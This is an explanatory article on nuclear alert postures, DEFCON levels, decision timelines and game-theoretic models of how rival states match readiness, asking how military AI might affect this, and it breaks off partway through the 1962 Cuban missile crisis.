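# Nuclear alert levels and artificial intelligence: whether and why rival states raise readiness together

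## What does it mean to put nuclear forces on alert?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Each keeps its weapons at some degree of readiness to fire, which specialists call its alert posture. Some missiles could launch within minutes of an order, while other weapons are in storage and would take hours or days to use. A government that fears an attack can shorten that time, and a rival that notices may do the same. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems that detect incoming attacks and to conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear ones. If this makes several nuclear-armed states feel less safe, will they raise their readiness together, and how dangerous would that be?

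Rival states can change readiness together in two ways. In matching, one state raises or lowers its readiness because a rival did. With a common cause, an outside event or a new technology leads several states to change readiness without reacting to each other. An observer would see much the same thing either way, such as two countries arming bombers in the same week, but the remedies differ. A promise of mutual restraint may stop matching, but it does little if each side is worried about something else. AI could plausibly lead to matching or act as a common cause. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that fear of falling behind in AI may push a state to plan on firing its missiles before an attack lands. That is closer to a common cause, since the trigger is a technology and a rival need not have gone on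 alert first.

### What physically changes

Raising readiness mostly means moving people and weapons. Commanders recall crews from leave. Ground staff load bombs and cruise missiles onto aircraft, as they did with B-52 bombers on Guam during an alert in 1973, according to Air & Space Magazine. Bombers fly to other airfields, truck-mounted missiles drive out of their garrisons and submarines put to sea. These moves, called dispersal, make the weapons harder to destroy. In states that store warheads apart from their missiles, technicians must first join the two, or "mate" them.

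Military planners call this process "generating" forces. Kristensen and McKinzie (2012), in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, note that US and Russian plans for it also include loading more warheads onto each missile. Some steps take much longer than others. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, estimated in its 2016 briefing *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that American bombers could be ready to take off within 24 hours and that four or five extra submarines could move into range of their targets within days.

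Alerts can also involve moving leaders to safety. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, senior White House officials received pink cards assigning them seats on evacuation helicopters. On 11 September 2001, the blast doors of the underground command post at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado closed when the alert level rose. Such sites are part of a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures that connect leaders to weapons.

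A government may also delegate the authority to fire, in case an attack cuts those links. In a declassified *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told the head of the bomber and missile force that the president had authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. Delegation can therefore be in place long before a crisis, and it is far harder for a rival to observe than a convoy of missile launchers.

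Even the visible steps are hard to interpret. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that Russia spread many of its strategic bombers across three additional bases in 2025. Ukrainian drones damaged several of the bombers that year. In a satellite photograph, bombers dispersed to escape drones would look much like bombers dispersed to prepare for nuclear war.

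### The DEFCON scale

The best-known formal scale of readiness is the US system of Defense Readiness Conditions, or DEFCONs. Before 1959 each US command had its own set of readiness conditions. A declassified history from NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, records the worry that so many different directives could cause "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". Some confusion had already occurred during an air defence exercise called Top Hand. The Joint Chiefs approved the uniform DEFCON system on 25 August 1959, and it took effect on 1 November. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) dates its first use to May 1960.

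A lower DEFCON number means greater readiness. The descriptions below follow the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*, and the code words are those NORAD listed for exercises.

| Level | Exercise term | Description |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal peacetime readiness |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Normal readiness, with more intelligence work and tighter security |
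| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Readiness above normal |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness, for war or imminent war |

These descriptions are vague because the details are in the prepared plans that each command carries out when the level changes. Commands can be at different levels. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, spent much of the Cold War at DEFCON 4, and during the Cuban crisis it went to DEFCON 2 while most other commands stopped at DEFCON 3.

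The DEFCON scale covers more than nuclear readiness. In January 1991, the captain of the battleship USS *Wisconsin* announced DEFCON 2 to his crew at the start of a conventional war against Iraq. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Air & Space Magazine that officials chose DEFCON 3 in September 2001 as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. As a side effect, it put the bomber and missile bases on short notice. A change of DEFCON is therefore only a rough guide to what the nuclear forces are doing, and the US military does not publish the current level.

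Other nuclear-armed states have their own alert arrangements, and outsiders know much less about them. For China, Kristensen and Korda can cite only US Defense Department descriptions of "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty", drills in which the missile force keeps some units at heightened readiness. No public table converts these into DEFCON levels, so comparing a Chinese or Russian order with an American one requires comparing what the forces do.

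### Crisis alerts and everyday postures

A crisis alert is a temporary increase in readiness that a government orders for a reason and later ends, while a standing posture is the readiness its forces keep on an ordinary day. Standing postures can change just as much, but more slowly. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the United States began keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock in 1961. It stopped in 1968, after one of them crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium. From then on it kept armed bombers waiting beside runways, until President George H. W. Bush ended that practice in 1991. American land-based missiles went on standing alert in 1962 and have stayed on it since. The Soviet Union never routinely kept armed bombers on alert, and until the early 1970s it had no warning system that would let it put missiles on alert.

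Standing alert has thus outlasted the confrontation that produced it. Kristensen and McKinzie call the reasoning circular, since American missiles are on alert because Russian missiles are, and vice versa. If they are right, two states can match each other's readiness by each declining, year after year, to lower it first, as well as by suddenly raising it. The alternative is de-alerting, which means deliberately making weapons slower to fire. Its critics fear a re-alerting race, in which each side rushes to restore readiness before the other in a later crisis.

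AI could affect both crisis alerts and standing posture. A false or ambiguous warning from an automated system might set off an alert within minutes. If a state slowly lost confidence that its weapons would survive an attack, its standing posture would change, perhaps over a decade.

### How many minutes leaders have

Much of the debate about standing posture is about what a state plans to do while enemy missiles are in the air. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast could take far less. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' account of the longer flight, American sensors detect the launch within three minutes, and officers at the warning centres have another three or four to judge whether the signal is genuine. Senior commanders then confer and brief the president, who has at most 12 minutes to choose a response,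 and probably many fewer. In a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), the launch order goes out between minutes 18 and 20, and crews authenticate it, unlock their weapons and send the launch signal between minutes 20 and 22. A leader's decision time is the period between a credible warning and the last moment to fire.

Launch on warning, in the strict sense, means firing within this window on evidence from one type of sensor, such as satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. Launch under attack also means firing before the warheads land, but only after a second type of sensor, normally ground radar, has confirmed the attack. If the order has to go out at minute 18 and the officers finish their assessment at minute 7, a president willing to act on satellite data alone would have about 11 minutes to decide. The first US warning radars, built in the late 1950s, gave 15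 minutes' notice or a little more, so waiting for a radar of that kind would leave about three minutes. Newer radars may give more notice, but waiting for confirmation would still leave less time to decide.

Writers do not distinguish consistently between "launch on warning" and "launch under attack". The US government uses the term "launch under attack" and stresses its multiple, independent sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers that term misleading, because nobody can be sure that a nuclear attack is under way until something explodes. Kristensen and Korda describe the Russian and American systems as requiring detection by two independent methods. They use "launch on warning" for the similar posture that China seems to be moving towards.

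Some US officials doubted the idea almost as soon as it entered the war plan. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, an army officer on the White House security staff, wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. He added that the missiles launched in reply would hit empty Soviet silos. Warning officers have also been slow. In two false alarms, they reportedly took eight minutes to sort out confusing data instead of the three or four allowed, and lost their posts for it.

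Both options differ from pre-emption, in which a state strikes first because it believes an attack is coming. A state that launches on warning waits until something is in flight. By the mid-1950s, according to the National Security Archive, American commanders readily assumed that they would send their bombers pre-emptively.

The remaining choice is to ride out the attack, establish what happened and then decide. Leaders could take hours or days because they would not have to decide before the warheads arrived. This option requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which depends on both weapons and NC3 surviving. Submarines usually provide the surviving weapons because an attacker cannot easily find them. Kristensen and McKinzie cite a US Defense Department report which concluded that even a Russian strike aimed at the American leadership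 could not prevent retaliation, mainly because of the submarines at sea. They infer that a submarine needs to be at sea and hidden, but not ready to fire within minutes.

Missiles in silos are more vulnerable. An enemy knows where they are, which exposes them to counterforce, meaning attack on the other side's nuclear weapons and their command system. Modern missiles make this worse by carrying several warheads, each with its own target. One attacking missile with ten warheads could, in principle, destroy ten silos and every warhead on the missiles inside them. The side that fires first gains from that exchange, and each government knows that the other can work this out. Crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, depends more on how many of a state's weapons would survive an attack than on how many it has.

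### Readiness in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American. Their estimates for each state are below. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the stockpile also includes usable warheads in storage.

| State | Deployed / stockpile | Everyday readiness | Basis for the readiness entry |
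|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 / 3,700 | Silo missiles and some submarines ready within minutes; bombers not on alert | Official policy |
| Russia | 1,796 / 4,400 | Many long-range missiles ready within minutes; short-range weapons in storage | Official policy; storage declared by Russia |
| United Kingdom | 120 / 225 | One submarine always at sea, with about 40 warheads | Patrol official; warhead load estimated |
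| France | 280 / 290 | A small number on high alert; aircraft-carrier weapons normally in storage | Estimated |
| China | 34 / 620 | Most warheads in storage; a few perhaps on missiles | Estimated, partly from US intelligence claims |
| India | 12 / 190 | Nearly all in storage; a few perhaps on one submarine at times | Estimated, very uncertain |
| Pakistan | 0 / 170 | Warheads stored apart from launchers | Estimated |
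| North Korea | 0 / 60 | No warheads thought to be deployed | Estimated |
| Israel | 0 / 90 | Warheads stored apart from launchers | Assumed; the government maintains ambiguity |

A deployed warhead is not necessarily on alert. The American count of deployed warheads includes about 300 weapons stored at bomber bases and at least 100 bombs in Europe. Russia and the United States together have close to 3,000 warheads on long-range missiles, and at least a quarter of these are not on high alert either, presumably because some of the submarines that carry them are in port.

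The smaller arsenals are harder to estimate. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, an online table since updated for 2026, list no deployed Indian warheads. But their total for India's stored warheads is 12 below their total for its stockpile, and they add in a footnote that one submarine may occasionally carry a few, so they disagree with the yearbook less than it seems. Official figures are also getting scarcer. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would do the same. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia had declared their deployed long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

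## Why would one state's alert make another raise its own?

A government can often see roughly what a rival has on alert, but it has to guess why. If it guesses that the rival is preparing to attack, it has a reason to raise its own readiness, and the rival then has to guess why it did so. The American economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether this kind of fear could by itself start a war that neither side wanted. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

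### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1980) starts with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may fear that the burglar is about to shoot, the burglar may fear that the householder fears this, and each added layer of suspicion looks like another reason to shoot first.

In Schelling's simplest mathematical model of this, the layers of fear did not matter. He gave each side a payoff of 1 if neither attacked, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attacked at once and minus 0.5 for being the victim of a surprise attack. He assumed a known chance that each side would attack even when it had more to gain by waiting, perhaps through a mistake or irrationality. If that chance is 20% on both sides, planning to wait is worth 0.64 and planning to attack is worth 0.4,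 so both wait. At 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better plan above 50%. Below that, each side can see that the other has too little reason to attack out of fear, so neither expects an attack to be any likelier than the original chance.

Fear builds up if people respond to it by degrees. A householder facing a burglar becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more nervous, and the burglar, seeing this, gets more nervous too. Schelling found that calculation can produce a similar effect in warning systems, which can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. For a given budget, a government that demands less evidence of an attack will act on more false alarms. If it thinks an attack has become more likely, it may sensibly accept less evidence before it fires. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to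 do the same. These adjustments either settle down or keep growing, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

A government that feels somewhat less safe can raise its alert level partway without deciding on war. Schelling's analysis therefore gives more reason to expect rivals to push each other into higher readiness than into a decision to attack.

### Precautions that look like an attack

Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a chapter on what he called the dynamics of mutual alarm. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints long passages from it. Schelling's main historical case is the outbreak of the First World War. Continental armies relied on reservists and railways, and a country prepared for war by taking the same steps it would take to start one. In 1914 Russia could mobilise fully as a precaution against Germany, but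 that would threaten Germany and might lead it to mobilise too. Russia could instead mobilise against Austria alone, but that would leave it open to a German attack, because its army could not convert a partial mobilisation into a full one.

Nuclear forces can create the same difficulty. Bombers that take off on a warning should at first fly towards their targets, since loitering would waste fuel if the war were real. If their commanders recall them, they land with tired crews and need fuel and maintenance, so they are less ready than before they left. Early missile designs that used refrigerated fuel had a similar flaw, because crews could not keep a fuelled missile ready indefinitely. In both cases the government must soon use its extra readiness or lose it, and its rival can work that out. Even moving civilians into shelters, which harms nobody, might look like a sign that an attack is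 coming, because it would be most useful before a war began.

### Would the rival match or back down?

The underlying problem is the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis also set out two opposite accounts of how threats go wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a handout for a course on American foreign policy, summarises both.

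In the spiral model, a state threatens a rival, believing this will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes that its threat was too mild and adds another. If this model is right, one alert leads to a second. In the deterrence model, the trouble starts when a state makes a concession, because the rival then expects more and may not believe a later threat. If this model is right, a firm alert makes the rival back down, and leaving readiness low is the dangerous choice.

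A government deciding whether to raise its alert level has to know which kind of rival it faces. A state that knows its aims are aggressive will probably see restraint as weakness, while a state that believes it is only defending itself will probably see an alert as a threat, even if outsiders regard it as the aggressor.

Governments sometimes mistake a fearful rival for an aggressive one, and sometimes do the reverse. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the alliance. Jervis uses the exchange to show how a spiral can take hold when an official is sure that the other side knows his country is peaceful, and so treats any countermeasure as proof of hostile intent. British governments made the opposite mistake in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as a leader with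 limited grievances that they could satisfy, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War.

A spiral can also start without a mistake. *The Security Dilemma Revisited (2011)* describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts that feed on misperception, and treat spirals that come from real competition for security as a separate, tragic kind. Better information could stop a spiral that rests on a misunderstanding, but it would do less when two governments each correctly judge the other's forces to be a danger.

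### A two-state alert game

Suppose two states each choose low or raised readiness without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival faces the same table. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival stays low | Rival raises |
|---|---|---|
| State stays low | 4 | 0 |
| State raises | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best when both stay at low readiness. A state that raises its readiness alone spends money, wears down equipment and risks accidents. A state that stays low while its rival raises does worst, because it is exposed to a first strike. Jervis illustrates the same order of preferences with the Stag Hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each may chase a rabbit instead for fear that somebody else will.

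Let p be the probability that the rival stays low. On average, staying low is worth 4p and raising is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Staying low is at least as good only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. A government that is 60% confident of its rival's restraint should therefore raise its alert, even though it would much prefer both to stay low.

Now suppose the state moves more of its weapons to submarines or hardened silos, so that they would probably survive an attack. This raises the payoff from being caught at low readiness from 0 to 1.5. Staying low is now worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), and the threshold falls to 1/3. The state needs less confidence that its rival will stay low, because being wrong would do it less harm. Jervis likewise argues that states a surprise attack cannot destroy need not match a rival's arms in peacetime, because they can wait and see what it does.

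A state can therefore gain from making its rival's forces safer, because a rival that is less afraid of being caught at low readiness is less likely to raise its alert level. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. According to Jervis, some American analysts argued in the late 1950s and early 1960s that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles.

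However, some ways of protecting weapons are themselves forms of alert. Narang and Sagan (2022) recall in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* that in the 1950s the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter wanted the United States to make its forces more alert, dispersed and mobile to discourage a deliberate attack, even though he warned that this would somewhat increase the risk of an unintended war. Hidden submarines largely avoid this trade-off, but bombers that depend on a quick take-off cannot.

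### How a small doubt can spread

In the alert game each state knows the other's payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies a case in which it does not. Two governments decide whether to build new weapons, and each knows only its own cost of doing so, which may be political or moral as well as financial. A government that does not build while its rival does loses an amount d. A government that builds alone gains a small amount μ, minus its cost. If its cost is below μ, it will build regardless of what its rival does. Even if such governments are very rare, the possibility of facing one can make an arms race certain.

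Suppose, for illustration, that d is 10, μ is 0.4, and a government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only 5% of possible governments would build regardless. But a government that faces a 5% chance of an armed rival should build if its own cost is below 0.88, which is true of 11% of possible governments. If the chance is 11%, then 18% should build. Repeating the calculation gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. In general, the fear spreads to all governments if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with a cost of c or less. It stops before reaching all of them if few enough governments have low costs.

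Talk can prevent an arms race even though it binds nobody. Baliga and Sjöström found an outcome in which moderately tough governments speak harshly, because they care most about knowing what the other side will do. If both governments speak harshly, both hold back, since each has revealed that it is not the kind that always arms. If only one speaks harshly, both arm. Governments that dislike arming speak mildly, then hold back if the other side was also mild. The most aggressive governments speak mildly too, so that they can arm while a rival holds back. As long as these aggressive governments are rare, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero.

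The model is about buying weapons, but alerts also have benefits and drawbacks that a rival cannot observe, so the same fear could plausibly spread through them. Baliga and Sjöström note that talk cannot solve a problem caused by an unreliable warning system, and that it does not help if striking first is so advantageous that a government would attack even a rival it expected to hold back.

### When matching is the wrong reply

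The alert game can show more precisely how much fear would make states abandon low readiness. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) separates two motives for attack. The predatory motive is what a state gains by attacking a peaceful rival. The pre-emptive motive is how much better off it would be fighting from the start than suffering a surprise attack. If both sides know exactly how much peace is worth, peace can last as long as neither has a predatory motive. If their private estimates differ even slightly, the pre-emptive motive matters too, and peace between equals survives only if a state would lose more by attacking a peaceful rival than by being caught unprepared.

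In the alert game, a state that raises its alert while its rival stays low gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A state that stays low while its rival raises gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. Low readiness fails the test because the second loss is larger. With secure forces, that loss shrinks to 0.5 and low readiness passes. In this game, low readiness passes exactly when its threshold is below 1/2. Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model fits alerts only approximately, because in the model the first attack ends the peace for good, whereas governments can cancel an alert.

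They also found that adding weapons on both sides can make peace either more or less secure. Very destructive weapons tend to help, because neither side gains much by hurrying if both face ruin anyway. This assumes that when arsenals are very large, a state caught by surprise ends up little worse off than one that fought from the start. That might not hold against counterforce weapons, since a state that waited could lose most of its missiles. Inequality sometimes helps too, because neither side has much to gain by pre-empting if one is far stronger, though the weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter an attack.

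Matching can also be a mistake because two raised alerts are too dangerous. Suppose, again as an illustration, that raising alone is worth 5 and that each state gets minus 1 if both raise. A state that is sure its rival will raise now does better to stay low and get 0. Jervis identifies this as the game of Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not give way. As the deterrence model predicts, a firm alert makes the rival back down. But both sides may commit before either sees what the other has done, and then both get the worst outcome.

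The political scientist Robert Powell argued in the late 1980s that an advantage from striking first need not make a crisis unstable if each side can also end it by giving way. In a passage that Isegoria reprints, Schelling even suggests that some instability may be useful because it makes governments careful, just as quarrelsome passengers might behave better in a canoe than in a rowing boat. This effect is hard to rely on because governments have to notice the instability first.

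### Alerts as signals

Besides protecting itself, a state may raise its alert to convince its rival that it is willing to fight. A government that is bluffing can say the same things as one that is not, so words alone are weak evidence. Schelling thought that displays of force were probably unimpressive unless they were costly or risky. Sending up bombers noisily may demonstrate very little if they face no danger and the only cost is some fuel.

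Mobilisation can be more convincing for two reasons, which the political scientist Branislav Slantchev combines in a model of military coercion. First, it costs money whether or not war follows, and a government that did not care about the dispute would be less willing to pay. Second, it improves the state's chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive and backing down less so. A nuclear alert could work in both ways, although dispersing vulnerable missiles would do more than cancelling leave to make backing down less attractive.

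The steps that make an alert convincing also make it alarming. The government raising the alert may mean that it will fight if its rival pushes further, but the rival sees forces that are now better placed to attack. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that a threatened state can stand firm or back down, but it can also look for allies, build arms, mobilise or strike first. An alert might therefore succeed in showing resolve and still lead the rival to raise its own.

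Trager also finds that even non-binding talk between adversaries can change what each believes about the other's intentions, which suggests that a government that orders an alert should also explain it. Jervis gives an example of reassurance from the Cuban missile crisis. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev signalled that he was willing to withdraw his missiles, he also stressed to President Kennedy that the Soviet Union understood it could not attack the United States successfully. Kennedy therefore had no reason to strike first in self-defence.

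### Richardson's equation

The alert game has only one round, while real alerts rise and fall over days and standing postures change over decades. James Fearon, another political scientist, makes a similar criticism of models that allow states a single round of arming. They are poorly suited to showing how a build-up develops or whether it settles down. An older approach does this directly. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, described arms races in the first half of the twentieth century with a pair of equations, which researchers have since tested on military spending. Applied to readiness, with the same coefficients for both states, they are:

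dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the two states' readiness, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The coefficient k measures how strongly each state reacts to the other's readiness. The coefficient a measures the drag from cost and fatigue, which grows with readiness. The last term, g, covers every reason for readiness that does not depend on the rival's actions. Matching is represented by k, and a common cause by a rise in g on both sides.

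If a is greater than k, the pressures balance and each state's readiness settles at g/(a − k). Otherwise, each increase provokes more than the drag can offset, and readiness grows without limit. Real forces have a maximum level of readiness, so they would presumably rise to it and stay there. The illustrative cases below all use a = 0.5.

| Case | k | g | Level at which each state settles |
|---|---|---|---|
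| Starting point | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Stronger common cause | 0.3 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Stronger matching | 0.357 | 1 | 7 |
| No matching | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| No matching, stronger common cause | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

A stronger common cause and stronger matching both lead to an alert level of 7, so the levels alone can't show which was responsible. A shock that reached only one state would help show the difference. If g rises to 1.4 in one state and stays at 1 in the other, the first settles at 6.25 and its rival at 5.75. The rival's increase can only come from matching, because it has no new worry of its own.

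The two causes can also work together. Without matching, the larger g adds 0.8 to each state's readiness. With k at 0.3, it adds 2, because each state reacts to the other's reaction. If a new technology, possibly AI, made both governments less confident in their forces, an agreement not to match would still bring readiness down from 7 to 2.8 in this example.

The drag also differs between weapons. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) lists the difficulty of keeping bombers on high alert for long periods as one of their main drawbacks. Missiles in silos can stay ready for years at much less cost. In Richardson's terms, they have a smaller *a*, and so a higher resting level for the same fear. This may be partly why American land-based missiles are still on alert and the bombers are not.

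A serious weakness of the equations is that each state reacts in fixed proportion to the other's current readiness, without considering that its own alert might cause the next one. Players in the alert game do think ahead, but the game leaves out the passage of time. It seems reasonable to trust the equations more for gradual changes in standing postures, where habit and budgets matter, and the game more for a leader's choice in a crisis.

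### Three or more nuclear powers

Most of this theory comes from the Cold War, when there were two main rivals. *Tripolar Instability* (Litwak, 2023) describes relations among the United States, Russia and China as triangular, because an action by one affects the other two. China would also see an American alert meant for Russia. If both responded, they would appear to be reacting to a common cause, even though each was matching the United States.

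A third state also makes restraint harder to justify. Suppose a state in the alert game gets the payoffs for facing a low-alert rival only if both of its rivals stay low, and that the rivals choose independently. To justify staying low itself, it needs at least a 2/3 probability that both will stay low, so it must be about 82% confident in each. With secure forces, 58% confidence in each would be enough.

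Adding a third state can make a more drastic difference in Richardson's equations. If each of three states reacts to both of the others as strongly as it once reacted to one, readiness settles at g/(a − 2k) if a is greater than 2k. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.3, two states would settle at 5, but three would never settle. These numbers are also illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that a state does not divide a fixed amount of attention between its rivals. If it did, k would be 0.15 towards each rival, and three states would settle at 5, just as two did.

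Alignments also affect readiness. Suppose two of the three states trust each other and react only to the third, with k back at 0.3 and g at 1. Readiness then settles again, but at about 11.4 for each partner and 15.7 for the state on its own. Jervis reached a similar conclusion from history. He argued that a state can feel safe at a level that does not frighten its neighbours only if it expects to have allies and expects few others to join an attack on it. His example is Germany before 1914, which lay between France and Russia and could not hold off both at once. Even if Germany had been content with its borders, it would have felt pressure to plan to defeat one of them quickly.

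Among today's nuclear powers, India may be in the most similar position. Narang and Sagan note that it bombed undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and lost at least twenty soldiers in a clash with China a year later. If India raised its readiness because of China, Pakistan would have to decide whether to believe that China was the reason. Pakistan also has the smaller economy and less room for a mistake.

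## Did nuclear powers raise their alerts together during the Cold War?

The theory of mutual alarm predicts that American and Soviet readiness rose together in Cold War crises. The main episodes to check are May 1960, October 1962, October 1969, October 1973 and November 1983. An episode counts as a match only if the second government knew about the first government's alert and raised its own nuclear readiness at least partly because of it.

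There is more evidence about American alerts than Soviet ones, because the US government has declassified many of its alert orders and unit histories. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the Soviet record of these events as fragmentary, drawn mostly from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. Much of what outsiders know about Soviet alerts comes from American eavesdropping, so a Soviet alert that the Americans missed may still be unknown.

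### May 1960: no visible reply

In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris in protest. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, report that American officials feared a Soviet move against the United States or its European allies. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, raised the alert level from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3 as a "prudent" step. Burr and Kimball mention no Soviet alert in reply.

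The Soviet Union could not have responded quickly with its nuclear forces. According to Podvig, a special directorate of the defence ministry kept the warheads in its own storage sites. To arm a missile or a bomber, the directorate's staff had to take the weapon out, move it to a meeting point and fit or load it there. Even the early missiles on duty had no warheads fitted. Some naval weapons were an exception, because crews took custody of them once they were on a ship.

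The United States had already raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the Suez crisis of 1956, and again when it sent marines to Lebanon in 1958. The Soviet Union made its threat in 1956 in a letter, in which Khrushchev asked the British prime minister to imagine stronger states attacking Britain with modern weapons. Khrushchev concluded that such threats worked, although Britain was already calling off its invasion of Egypt when the letter arrived.

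In a 1985 article, *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the American alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973 and found that leaders often had a poor grasp of what their orders set in motion. In 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates wanted commanders to be quietly ready, but his order led to a worldwide alert that soon attracted public attention. A rival trying to guess the reason for the alert would have been interpreting an action that Gates had not quite intended.

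### 1962: three Soviet alerts and one American one

In 1962 the Soviet Union raised its alert first, almost six weeks before the Cuban crisis became public. According to a declassified internal history by the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, on 11 September Soviet forces suddenly went to their highest readiness since the start of the Cold War. The units at the top level were mostly defensive, but activity among the offensive forces was also unprecedented. Moscow cancelled the alert ten days later.

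The reason for the Soviet alert is uncertain. The Soviet Union was secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba, and the NSA's historian thought Moscow might have suspected that President Kennedy had found out. The National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008) points to another possible reason. On the same day, the Soviet government publicly complained that Kennedy's request for authority to call up reservists might foreshadow an attack on Cuba. Either explanation would make the alert a reaction to the United States, but neither involves an American nuclear alert.

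The United States did not match the alert either. Kennedy did not yet know about the missiles. On 19 September, while the Soviet alert was still on, American intelligence concluded in an estimate that putting offensive missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet practice. US forces did not go to DEFCON 3 until 22 October. A government that sees no reason for a rival to attack can apparently observe an exceptional alert from start to finish without raising its own alert level.

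Soviet forces began a second, preliminary alert on 15 October. An American U-2 had photographed the missile sites the day before, and analysts in Washington identified the missiles on the afternoon of the 15th. Kennedy saw the pictures on the 16th. The United States had not yet taken any military measures against the missiles, so the alert cannot have been a response to such measures. Soviet planners had expected October to be their most dangerous month, because the sites would be visible from the air before the missiles were ready to fire. The alert may simply have been a precaution for that period.

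American forces went to higher stages of alert in the days before Kennedy's televised speech of 22 October (Norris 2012, *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*). Ritter (2012), in *SAC during the 13 Days of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that Strategic Air Command put 132 missiles on alert on 19 October.

The Soviet bloc used direction-finding stations, which locate radio transmitters, to track American and NATO readiness, much as the Americans were tracking Soviet readiness. The NSA worked this out by intercepting the stations' traffic. NSA's *A Reconsideration of the Role of SIGINT during the Cuban Missile Crisis* adds details from Soviet archives that opened after the Cold War. Before Kennedy's speech, Soviet military intelligence had noticed more aircraft in Puerto Rico, more ships in the Caribbean and an alarming rise in the number of American bombers on alert. It had also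 overheard orders for senior officers to be on call at the Pentagon.

Soviet leaders largely ignored all this. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, thought an American attack on Cuba "almost beyond belief". Soviet leaders had good information about American readiness but did not match it while they had a comforting explanation for it.

That changed when Kennedy gave a speech announcing a naval blockade and said that the United States would answer any missile fired from Cuba with a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union. US forces went to DEFCON 3. Soviet forces then went to what the NSA calls an extraordinarily high state of alert. Their air defence units and tactical air forces (the shorter-range aircraft that support armies) reached the highest level that American listeners had ever observed. Soviet offensive forces stopped short of their highest stage. Long-range bombers continued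 normal training, and their commanders made sure that the Arctic bases they would need for an attack on America were usable but did not send bombers there.

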